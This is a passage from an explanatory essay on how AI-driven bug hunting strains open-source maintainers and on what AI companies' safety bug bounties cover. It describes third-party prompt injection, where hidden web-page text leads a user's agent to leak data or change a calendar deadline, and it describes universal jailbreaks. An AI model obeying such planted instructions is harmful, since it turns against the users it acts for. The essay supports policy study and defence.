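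Trends in the number of reports also differ widely between projects. curl, a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has described its security reports in *The pressure* (2026) and other blog posts. According to figures from HackerOne, reports to curl rose sharply over four quarters, while reports to other open-source programmes that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly. Stenberg suspects that money was a large part of the reason, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the other programmes paid too.

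Disasters can also redirect attention. OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relied on, contained the Heartbleed flaw for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014, and the publicity brought OpenSSL new funding. Stenberg admits he is jealous of projects that once shipped a terrible bug, because some of them then got the money to hire several engineers. Heartbleed does not show how common such neglect is, since people remember it because it was so serious.

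A better test would be to search many projects with the same method and compare the results with how much attention each project had received. Until recently, this would have required too many skilled people.

### What changed when AI made searching cheap

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model exceptionally good at finding security flaws, so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update from 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Several reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

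Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. In the results up to May, the number of findings fell sharply at each stage that needed human work.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws of every severity | 23,019 |
| High or critical in the model's estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that experts had assessed | 1,752 |
| Valid flaws among those assessed | 1,587 (90.6%) |
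| Flaws whose high or critical severity the experts confirmed | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Serious flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to the projects | 530 |
| Serious disclosed flaws that the projects had patched | 75 |

Anthropic has a commercial interest in its model's reputation, but six independent security firms made most of the assessments. A validity rate of 90.6% is very high for automated searching, though it applies only to flaws that the model had rated as serious, not to the other 16,817 candidates. Anthropic projects that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws, assuming that the unassessed ones resemble the 1,752 assessed. The update does not explain how the firms chose which flaws to assess, so the projection is a reasonable estimate but not a confirmed count.

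The 530 serious disclosures include some from outside the assessed group. Some maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project, asked to receive reports without waiting for an expert to check them. Anthropic had sent these maintainers 1,129 unvetted bugs, 175 of which the model rated as serious.

These results also show how much earlier searches had missed. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, even though bounty hunters and Mozilla's own staff had been reporting Firefox flaws for well over a decade. AI also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its focus on security. In wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, Mythos Preview found a way to forge security certificates, which could have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. Even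 well-known software can therefore contain code that nobody has examined properly.

curl seems at first to be a counterexample. Mythos Preview found only one low-severity problem in its first scan, which Stenberg credits to decades of careful engineering. Yet reports from other people kept arriving, and halfway through one release cycle the project had already confirmed 12 vulnerabilities, a record for curl. A nearly clean scan by a very capable model had not exhausted the supply.

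Faster searching makes it more practical to examine neglected software, because a person no longer has to spend weeks on each project, but it does not guarantee that anyone will. Anthropic scanned projects that together underpin much of the internet, which is a sensible place to begin but leaves out many smaller packages. Its totals combine all the projects, so readers cannot tell from them whether the less famous ones had more flaws.

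AI may also make searches more alike. The slides for Stenberg (2026), *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, present duplicates as a result of several people running the same tools. If hunters used to find different bugs because they had different habits, a thousand hunters who all run the same model on the same code may find far fewer distinct bugs than a thousand who work in their own ways.

### The bottleneck moves to triage

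Before AI tools became common, too few people were looking for bugs, and bounties helped attract more. curl's programme began in April 2019 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for just over $100,000 in rewards. This was good value for software on billions of devices, and Stenberg considered the programme a success for most of the time it ran.

The trouble grew in 2025, when people began sending large numbers of unchecked, AI-written reports. Some described functions that did not exist or crashes that never happened. In earlier years more than 15% of submissions were real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the rate fell below 5%. A drop from 15% to 5% raises the number of reports the team must examine for every real vulnerability from about seven to 20, and a false report can take a long time to disprove.

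curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, and the flood largely dried up. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the money, because the project moved its reporting system from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. GitHub's system lacked features the team needed, including a way to publish invalid reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

The number of reports then rose again, and this time they were much better. Stenberg dates the change to around March. By the time of *The pressure*, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, averaging more than one a day. They were detailed and often technically correct, so they took longer to assess. Stenberg was spending almost every working day on them and worried about the health of the other maintainers.

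curl received more good reports than ever while paying nothing, which doesn't fit well with the theory that hunters choose targets by how much they pay. Payment matters less when a search takes little time or money, and some people may report bugs for recognition or because they want safer software. curl's fame probably matters too, so the maintainers of a little-known project can't expect the same attention just because the tools are cheap.

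By autumn 2026 few of the new reports were nonsense, but the team now had to separate vulnerabilities from the many ordinary bugs that an attacker could not use. In his slides, Stenberg describes AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context. The team needed hours or days to assess each report, but could usually fix a confirmed problem quickly. The slides list more than 25 other projects under the heading of overload, including the Linux kernel, Python and Firefox.

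Other programmes had similar difficulties. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its bug bounty payments in April. It now accepts AI-assisted reports only from people who have checked the flaw themselves and can prove it with screenshots, according to heise online's *Due to AI*.

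The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid for curl's rewards, stopped taking new submissions at the end of March. It had spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne said AI had upset the balance between the two. HackerOne earns money from bounty programmes and has an interest in how people interpret the pause, but maintainers with no stake in its business report the same shift.

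#### Google's suspension

Google's open-source programme, one of the two that Wang and colleagues had used for comparison, opened in August 2022 and paid between $100 and $31,337 for a flaw. On 1 October 2026, Google announced that it would stop accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. Google blamed a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which it said were not valid. It plans to redesign the programme and give an update in the first quarter of 2027.

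The suspension is narrower than some headlines implied. Google still accepts reports about the programme's supply chain, meaning the systems that build and distribute the software. Its other bounties remain open, and it encouraged hunters to work on those instead. Some presumably will, which would move attention away from Google's open-source products regardless of how many flaws they contain.

Google had first tried a milder remedy in March, when it began to demand stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying rewards for certain less serious flaws, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). Some reports included invented explanations of how to trigger a bug, and others identified real coding mistakes in parts of a program that never run.

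Google was complaining about invalid reports while curl was praising the quality of those it received. One possible reason is that Google still paid, which gave people an incentive to submit a hundred doubtful reports in the hope that one would earn a reward. The two may also judge reports differently, since a maintainer could find a report of a real bug useful even if the bug doesn't affect security, while a bounty programme could count it as invalid. Neither organisation has published enough detail to confirm either explanation.

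#### What the bottleneck does to prices

Finding a possible flaw can now cost far less than checking it. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software and so benefits when rival methods look expensive. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The half hour is an assumption, and better tools might discard many findings automatically, but even a tenth of that review cost would be about 40 times the cost of the scan.

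Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from its own scan, and now thinks progress is limited by how fast people can verify, disclose and patch flaws. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down its reports. The figure of 75 patches out of 530 overstates the delay, because Anthropic published it early in the 90 days that projects normally get before a flaw becomes public. The figure also probably leaves out some patches that projects released without announcing them.

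Bounty programmes are changing their rewards in response. SecurityWeek reported that Google has reduced some rewards for individual Chrome bugs but still offers up to $250,000 for a complete attack on the browser. Google expects to pay more in total in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, predicts that routine findings will earn less as AI makes them easier to produce. In an interview in Zorz (2026), *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, Sprague argued that AI makes a large crowd of human hunters more valuable, as one would expect the head of HackerOne to argue. Some of the company's figures fit this claim. Its payouts rose by 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and 68% of the hunters it surveyed said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties. But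 payouts can also rise because there are more programmes or more bugs, so the increase does not establish that the crowd has an advantage over machines.

If hunters do move towards complex bugs that pay more, finding routine flaws in little-known software will depend even more on automated searches. Those searches cost little to run, but a small project may have only one or two volunteers to deal with the results. Paying someone to find a flaw does little good if the only person who understands the code has no time to read the report.

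### Why a crash is easier to check than a legal answer

Security research has a great advantage over much of AI evaluation because there is a reliable way to confirm many software bugs. If a file makes a program crash, anyone with the program can open the file and see the crash. Google now wants hunters to keep reports short and include a *reproducer*, a file or set of steps that triggers the bug again, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. AI models can build and run reproducers too, so a model can test many guesses and discard most of the wrong ones before a person sees them.

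A crash only proves that something is broken. Someone still has to decide whether an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage would follow, and this is now much of the work at curl. Similarly, of the flaws they assessed, the Glasswing experts accepted 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical in severity.

Other security flaws cause no crash. Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, gives the example of a refund process that customers can abuse. The software may run exactly as its programmers wrote it, and a tester can recognise the problem only by knowing what the company meant the process to do. Sprague has a reason to emphasise work that still needs people, but the example is sound, because a machine also cannot find the problem unless it is told what the company intended or can work it out.

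Some AI failures are as easy to confirm as a crash. For example, a computer can check whether a program written by an assistant runs. The farmer's wrong deadline is harder to confirm, like the problem with the refund process. Repeating the question would show that the assistant gives the same answer every time, but not that the answer is wrong. Other failures are harder still, such as a sympathetic reply that may have encouraged a false belief, because competent reviewers may disagree even when they have all the facts.

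Suppose an AI system flagged 3,560 legal answers in the farmer's language as doubtful, as many as the scan produced in Contrast Security's example. At 30 minutes each, checking them would take 1,780 hours, about a year of full-time work for one lawyer. A country of two million people may have only a few dozen land lawyers, who already have clients.

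## Who is paid or protected for reporting an odd AI behaviour?

A lawyer who checked the assistant's answers and found errors would need somewhere to report them, and might hope to be paid. The most promising place is probably the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened to the public in March, because it accepts problems that could cause real harm even if they are not security vulnerabilities.

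Many of the problems on OpenAI's list involve agents. In *third-party prompt injection*, for example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page so that a visitor's AI agent reads them and sends the attacker private data. OpenAI also rewards reports of other harmful actions by agents, leaks of its proprietary information, and ways to bypass its account restrictions.

*Jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules, are generally out of scope. OpenAI says it won't pay for one that only produces rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. It runs separate private bounties for some more serious harms. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get the model to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions.

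OpenAI may still pay case by case for reports of behaviour that is not on the list, if a flaw creates a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The programme's other rules may narrow this considerably. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, a report must describe a design or implementation flaw that an attacker can abuse to cause material harm. OpenAI also does not reward "requests for general product improvements".

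OpenAI pays researchers at most $7,500 for reporting an abuse or safety risk, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. An exceptional critical security finding can earn a base reward of $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000, according to Pogorelec's November article *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). If the safety maximum has not changed since March, the top security payment is about 23 times as large. Google's veteran bug hunters moved towards the targets that paid more, so skilled hunters at OpenAI will probably favour security too.

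### What Anthropic and Google pay for

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is much narrower. It pays only for *universal* jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of prompts, that get past the company's filters and reveal detailed information about biological threats. Researchers apply through HackerOne. Accepted researchers get free access to a model for testing and a confidential set of harmful biological questions. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement that forbids them to reveal any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even one the company has already fixed.

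Google launched a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025. It covers attacks that change a victim's account, leak sensitive data or steal a model's parameters, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. An attack that alters a victim's data can earn up to $20,000 in a flagship product such as Google Search and up to $15,000 in a standard one such as AI Studio. Bonuses can raise the top payment to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

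The amounts below date from October 2025 for Google, March 2026 for OpenAI's safety programme, May 2026 for Anthropic and November 2026 for OpenAI's security programme.

| Programme | Rewarded | Excluded | Who may take part | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | General jailbreaks | The public, through Bugcrowd | $7,500 |
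| OpenAI, security | Vulnerabilities in products and systems | Content of model answers, under the 2024 rules | The public, through Bugcrowd | $172,000 with bonuses |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Narrow jailbreaks and all other subjects | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | $35,000 |
| Google, AI products | Attacks on users' accounts and data, theft of models | Jailbreaks, alignment problems, false statements | The public | $30,000 with bonuses |

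A public programme may still pay most of its money to a select group. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025, where bug hunters filed more than 70 reports on AI products and earned over $400,000. By that October, Google had paid just over $430,000 in total for AI-related reports (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). If the two figures count the same kinds of report, the event accounts for nearly all of that total.

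### Faults that appear only sometimes

OpenAI requires a third-party prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time to qualify for a bug bounty, but its announcement does not apply this threshold to other issues. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the threshold as a rule for all submissions and calls it far too high a burden. The general rules, as quoted in the critique, require issues to be "consistently reproducible" but make an exception for unreliable exploits with a high impact if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke.

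If OpenAI did apply the 50% rule to everything, it would exclude faults that harm many people. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous answer to a common medical question in one reply per 1,000. If people ask that question ten million times, they will get the dangerous answer about 10,000 times. But a reviewer who repeats the question 20 times has a 2% chance of seeing it. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to ask nearly 3,000 times.

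Google's reviewers have had trouble reproducing the AI behaviours people report. Brown and Jaycox (2024) explain in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that when a reported behaviour fails to appear, staff can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the behaviour happens about once in a hundred tries. Even a well-written report with a video is sometimes not enough. Closely related models can respond differently to the same prompt, and a fault may vanish and come back as training changes.

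A high success-rate threshold saves reviewers a lot of time, but an attack's success rate is a poor guide to the harm it can do. An attacker who sends the same malicious email to a million people's agents would get 10,000 victims from a success rate of 1%.

The farmer's wrong deadline is easier to reproduce than the medical fault. If the assistant gives the wrong deadline half the time, the fault would just meet even the 50% rule, and the obstacle is instead the scope of the programmes.

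### Reporting the farmer's deadline

Suppose the local lawyer notices the error, which an ordinary user might not, and reports it to the company behind the assistant.

If that company is OpenAI, the lawyer's best chance is the case-by-case clause. The path to harm is direct, since the farmer relied on the answer and lost the appeal. But nobody attacked the farmer, and the remedy is not discrete. The lawyer can supply the right number, but OpenAI has no single line of code in which to change 30 to 15. It could give the assistant an instruction about this statute, but that would not fix any errors about other statutes. A reviewer could reasonably class the report as a request for a general product improvement.

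OpenAI's security bounty would not help either. In its 2024 rules, the company excluded problems with the content of answers unless they also had a verifiable effect on security, and directed people to a feedback form instead.

Anthropic's programme would turn the lawyer away at once, because the error is not a jailbreak and has nothing to do with biology.

Google's earlier AI bounty excluded "factually inaccurate responses" and *hallucinations*, which are false statements that a model presents as fact (Google, 2023). TechRadar reports that the 2025 programme also excludes hallucinations.

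The lawyer might have a better chance of being paid if someone had caused the error deliberately. Suppose the farmer's neighbour hid text in a web page, and the text made the farmer's AI agent move the deadline in an online calendar. The farmer would lose the same strip of land, but the lawyer could now report an attack on a user's data, the kind of problem that both OpenAI and Google pay for. Bounties come from computer security, where there is usually an attacker, and what they cover still depends more on how a harm happens than on how bad it is.

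The lawyer is left with the feedback button. Kotsovinos and Flynn argue that it is the right tool for problems with content, because it records details such as the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This is an advantage over most of the reporting systems in the *FLARE-AI* comparison, which did not prompt users for such details. But users are not paid for reports made through the button, so it gives nobody a reason to look for errors.

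### Why there is no public number for a wrong answer

A security researcher who finds a software flaw may also get a public record of it. A *CVE number* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifies a single flaw, so that people discussing or repairing it know they mean the same one. OpenAI can assign these numbers for its own products. Its policy (OpenAI, 2025) covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour, which OpenAI asks people to report through other channels.

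OpenAI does not explain the exclusion at length, but the exclusion fits the purpose of the numbers. They are most useful for software that people install themselves, because those people need to know which version is faulty and when to update. OpenAI generally does not reserve a number even for a security flaw on its own servers, which it can fix without users doing anything.

A wrong answer is also hard to number because it is unclear how far the flaw extends. In the farmer's case, the flaw could be the 30-day answer alone, wrong answers about every deadline in that country's land code, or a general tendency to apply the law of larger neighbouring countries.

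Still, without a shared record, the bank and the legal-aid charity whose chatbots run on the same model have no obvious place to look up the error. A second lawyer who finds it can't tell whether the developer already knows. If the developer corrects the answer and a later model gets it wrong again, outsiders may not realise the error is a repeat. Independent collections such as the AI Incident Database fill part of the gap, but Gaikwad pointed out that they draw mostly on English-language news.

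### Who bears the cost of a report

The person who reports a flaw does the work, but other users get most of the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lawyer spends $200 worth of time on the report, and that a correction would save 20 families a year from losing $2,000 each. The families would gain $40,000 a year, but they don't know they are at risk, so they won't offer to pay the lawyer. The company might spend $500 to have a local expert check the report, and it would earn almost nothing extra from one correct answer in a small market.

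A reward of $250 would cover the lawyer's time, but it would also attract reports from other people. If one report in 20 were valid, roughly the rate at curl during its flood of AI-written reports, the company would spend $10,000 checking reports for every real error it found. That is well below the $40,000 the families would gain, but the company would bear the whole cost.

The company also decides which reports count. Anthropic judges jailbreaks by its "sole criteria and discretion", and OpenAI reserves the same freedom over its rewards. According to the forum critique, OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six reports, with an average payment of $250 over the latest three months. The critique's preferred explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust. Its alternative explanations are that few people know about the programme, or that OpenAI interprets the rules strictly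 to save money. OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts and rejects, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

#### The companies' reasons for a narrow scope

According to OpenAI's 2024 rules, safety problems in models are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of Google's bounty. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who uses it, so its impact on other users is hard to assess. It is also hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid. Finally, a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so a complete fix may be impossible.

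The second and third of these reasons apply to the farmer's deadline, but the first does not, because anyone else who asks will get the same wrong answer. If an assistant made 10,000 separate mistakes about the laws of small countries, a company that paid $250 for each would owe $2.5 million, and hunters would have more reason to report the mistakes that are easiest to find than the worst ones.

Companies also worry about weak reports, and that worry will have grown after the flood that, as Keverenge described, led Google to stop taking reports on its open-source products. But early reports about AI were not unusually poor. Google received more than 140 in the first year of its AI bounty, and about one in six led a product team to take corrective action, a rate similar to that of its other programmes.

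Even the forum critique, which proposes much broader bounties, would exclude most factual errors for now because companies already warn users that answers may be wrong. It proposes rewarding reports of these errors once companies' own tests stop finding new ones. That condition could work for medical questions in English, but it is less suitable for a small country's land law, where a company may find no errors because it has never run any tests.

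Grants may suit this work better than bounties. Brown and Jaycox said in 2024 that Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study problems outside the bounty's scope, including jailbreaks. A similar grant could pay a lawyer to check 200 legal deadlines in one country and report how many the assistant got wrong. Someone would still have to choose the country, but the developer would learn about a whole domain from one report and would not have to settle who found which error first.

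### Standard reports, legal protection and coordination

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed proposals for reform. Its 34 authors include specialists in security, machine learning and law. It proposes that researchers use a standard report for AI flaws, that companies accept reports of a broad range of flaws and protect the people who submit them, and that new infrastructure pass reports to everyone affected.

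In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel describe a standard report that would name the system, say when it was tested, explain how to reproduce the flaw and list any policies it violates. For problems with a model's answers, the report would also state how often the bad answer appears. The lawyer could write that the assistant gave the wrong deadline in 26 of 50 attempts, and attach the relevant article of the land code. A reviewer could then check the rate and compare the assistant's answer with the correct one, without having to guess whether the lawyer had seen a fluke.

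Measuring a rare fault takes many more attempts. A researcher who used a program to ask the medical question 10,000 times might break a company's terms of service, which may forbid automatic data collection. Longpre and Appel therefore ask companies to offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the company's rules for testing. The lawyer, who asked a few dozen questions by hand, needs this protection much less than someone who uses a program to test a thousand statutes.

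The third proposal is for a Disclosure Coordination Center. Flaws often appear in several companies' models, so reporting one to a single developer leaves the others uninformed. If one model gives the 30-day limit, others trained on similar text may give it too. The centre would pass the lawyer's report to the developers and to businesses that use their models, then make it public after a delay. But it would have to triage reports itself, and would need access to people who can read the land code.

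The proposals have support from inside the industry. People affiliated with 24 organisations, including Google and Microsoft, helped write the paper. Jaycox, a co-author, also co-wrote Google's explanation of why the company excluded jailbreaks. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which sell the kind of reporting platform that Longpre and Appel recommend, also took part.

#### Changes since the proposals

Some later changes move toward what Longpre, Klyman and colleagues wanted. OpenAI's safety bounty covers more than security flaws, although it still excludes general jailbreaks and has no category for factual errors.

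OpenAI's 2024 security rules already offered a form of safe harbour for research on model behaviour, though they offered no bounty for it. To be protected, researchers had to follow the company's conditions, including keeping vulnerabilities confidential until OpenAI authorised their release. According to SecurityWeek, the safety bounty follows the same rules with some additions, so the protection probably applies there too.

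There has been less progress on standard reports, judging by the 2026 *FLARE-AI* comparison. Google's feedback button records useful details, but it covers only Google's own products.

Confidentiality can also hinder coordination between companies. A researcher in Anthropic's programme who finds that a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model needs Anthropic's express permission before telling the competitor. Secrecy is sensible for instructions that might help someone make a biological weapon, and a coordination centre could share such findings privately. A report that an assistant gave the wrong appeal deadline needs no secrecy, but one developer's correction will not help a farmer who uses another company's assistant unless someone passes the report on.

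## What do audits cover, and what does random selection add?

Academic researchers can audit an online platform without a bounty or an invitation. They run searches on Google or set up accounts on YouTube, and record what the platform shows them. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviews 176 of these studies, published up to the end of 2024. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, a label for the societies behavioural scientists study most.

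The United States was a setting for 100 of the studies, followed by Germany with 24 and the UK with 10. The choice of countries was unclear in another 44. Brazil, one of the world's largest democracies, appeared in five. Of the 175 audits where language was relevant, 132 examined content in English and 15 in German, the second most common language. None focused on Hindi, which has about 609 million speakers.

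The choice of platforms was also narrow. Google Search was audited 67 times and YouTube 31 times, while Instagram and LinkedIn were audited twice each. Of the 46 studies that looked at how platforms treat or portray groups of people, 38 considered gender, and 32 of those treated it as binary. Age and race appeared in 17 studies each, socio-economic situation in five and religion in three.

Lack of access does not explain this pattern, because Urman and colleagues included only systems that the public can use directly almost anywhere. Where the auditors work explains part of it, since 96 studies had at least one author working in the US. But researchers in Switzerland contributed to 15 audits, yet no audit in the review focused on Switzerland. The review's English search terms could have missed some work, but trial searches in German, French, Spanish, Italian, Russian and Chinese found no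 further tests of real systems.

### Which gaps persisted after 2020

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 earlier audits and sorted them by the problem they looked for. Of these, 29 were about distortion, which means presenting information in a way that obscures reality. Another 21 were about discrimination, seven about wrong predictions or classifications, and five about the misuse of personal data or other people's content.

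| Type of system | Bandy, 62 audits | Urman and colleagues, 176 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 25 (40%) | 78 (44%) |
| Recommendation | 8 (13%) | 55 (31%) |
| Advertising | 12 (19%) | 20 (11%) |
| Generative AI | 0 | 13 (7%) |

Audits continued to concentrate on search and distortion. Distortion has accounted for more than two-thirds of audits in every year since 2018, according to Urman and colleagues. Bandy had asked for more work on advertising, but advertising's share of audits fell. Part of the fall may be due to different inclusion rules, since Bandy also counted systems that the public cannot use directly, such as those in criminal justice.

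Some gaps narrowed. Bandy said audits had neglected Twitter, TikTok and LinkedIn, and the later review found 14 audits of Twitter and five of TikTok. Bandy did not count countries or languages, so comparing the two reviews can't show whether the geographical imbalance has grown.

Neither review suggests that auditors ignore factual errors. The quality of information has been one of their most common concerns since 2017.

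### Counts that include chatbots

Only seven of the 176 audits examined ChatGPT. Urman and colleagues think they missed some work on generative AI, because researchers who test chatbots often don't call it auditing.

Newer counts show that research on language models, the technology behind chatbots, also favors English. According to *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), a 2025 survey by Röttger and colleagues found that 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were only in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a review of nearly 300 publications that found a persistent and growing language gap in safety research. Neither finding shows which countries' laws or which professions the research covered.

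One recent audit comes close to the farmer's problem. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) tested whether the language of a question affects which country's institutions a chatbot assumes in its answer, and found that it did in seven models from the US and China. But it compared only English and Chinese, and did not study whether users relied on the answers. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) tested seven chatbots on nine conspiracy theories, and calls for future work on theories little known outside their own country. In both cases, the researchers knew about the gap and left it for later.

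Audits of AI systems in government use are even scarcer in some regions. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems over ten years in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. The paper comes from Eticas, an auditing organisation that would benefit if funders required more audits, as the paper recommends. The count leaves out unpublished work, including Eticas's own audit of a child-welfare system that scores 3.9 million children. Eticas delivered that report in March 2020, but it was never released.

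### Two ways to choose a target

Most auditors use *risk-based selection*, examining the cases where they expect trouble. In a *random audit*, they instead choose what to examine by lottery.

Suppose an evaluation team can check 100 answers a month. It has found errors in an assistant's medical answers before, so it checks 100 more and finds 20 errors, which justifies another month on medicine. The assistant's answers about land law may be wrong 30% of the time, but nobody has checked them, so the team's records contain no land-law errors and medicine appears to be the problem.

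If 2% of all the assistant's answers were wrong, a random sample of 100 would turn up about two errors, so the team would have to check ten times as many answers to find each one. But the sample would let the team estimate the error rate across everything the assistant does, including subjects that nobody on the team had thought of. The estimate from 100 answers would be rough, and the sample might contain no land law.

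#### How the US audit regulator mixes the two

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of accounting firms that audit companies on US stock markets. It selects some audits at random, but it picks most because they seem to carry a higher risk of serious misstatement, according to its *Basics of Inspections*. For 2025, the PCAOB planned to keep emphasising sectors where inspectors had already found more deficiencies, which is the same loop as in the medical example. The inspected firm cannot influence the choice. The PCAOB also warns that an inspection report gives no assurance that the firm's work is free of other deficiencies.

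A mostly risk-based sample makes it hard to tell how common deficiencies are. In 2015 the board's chairman, James Doty, asked whether some random selection would support better inferences about how widespread they were (Whitehouse, 2015, *Compliance Week*).

Deficiencies at the four largest firms fell sharply between 2024 and 2025. An article on CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), a Columbia Law School site, reported a calculation that random variation would produce such a fall only once in 14,000 times. The article could not establish whether the firms had improved, the inspectors had changed their methods or the regulator had become more lenient. Drawing a random sample in the same way every year would rule out a change in which audits the inspectors picked as an explanation, but not a change in how strictly they judged them.

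### What random tax audits showed in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs random audits alongside its ordinary ones through its National Research Program. The random audits made up about 2% of audited returns for the tax year 2014. The program divides taxpayers into groups and draws a random sample from each, and examiners check nearly every line of the sampled returns. By contrast, about 70% of all IRS audits take place by post, and these usually concern a few items.

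In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of audit to study whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The IRS doesn't record race, so the team estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and checked the method against voter records from North Carolina. Across about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

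That disparity came from the records of ordinary audits, and random audits helped explain it. One possible explanation was that Black taxpayers underreported more tax. We can't use ordinary audits to test this, because they reveal errors only on the returns that the IRS chose to examine. Economists call this the *selective labels problem*. To avoid it, Elzayn and colleagues pooled 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014, which showed how much tax people had underreported, whether or not anyone suspected them.

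The team focused on people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, because most of the disparity arose there. It treated the claimants in the random sample as the whole population, ranked their returns by different rules, and calculated who would be audited if the IRS examined the top 1.45%, its actual audit rate for this group.

| Rule for selecting returns | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
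|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Most tax underreported, from any cause | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Most tax underreported, as predicted by a model | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest overclaim of refundable credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest overclaim of credits, as predicted by a model | 2.84% | 1.09% |

If the IRS had looked for the largest total underreporting, it would have audited Black claimants less often than others. The largest amounts were mostly due to people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black. The IRS instead used its main programme for these claimants to look for people who had claimed credits they were not entitled to. Selecting returns by predicted overclaims produces almost the same disparity as the real system. The details of the real system are confidential, so this is strong circumstantial evidence rather than a direct test.

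The IRS did not use race as an input, and its audit selection may have worked well for the errors it was designed to catch. But the IRS could not tell from its ordinary records how much it was missing elsewhere. An AI evaluator who ranks tests by one kind of failure, such as offensive language, could miss other failures for the same reason.

Random selection does not help examiners recognise an error. Elzayn and colleagues note that even these intensive audits miss some underreporting, mainly among people with very high incomes. An evaluator who drew the farmer's question at random would still need the land code to check the answer.

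### Brazil's audit lottery

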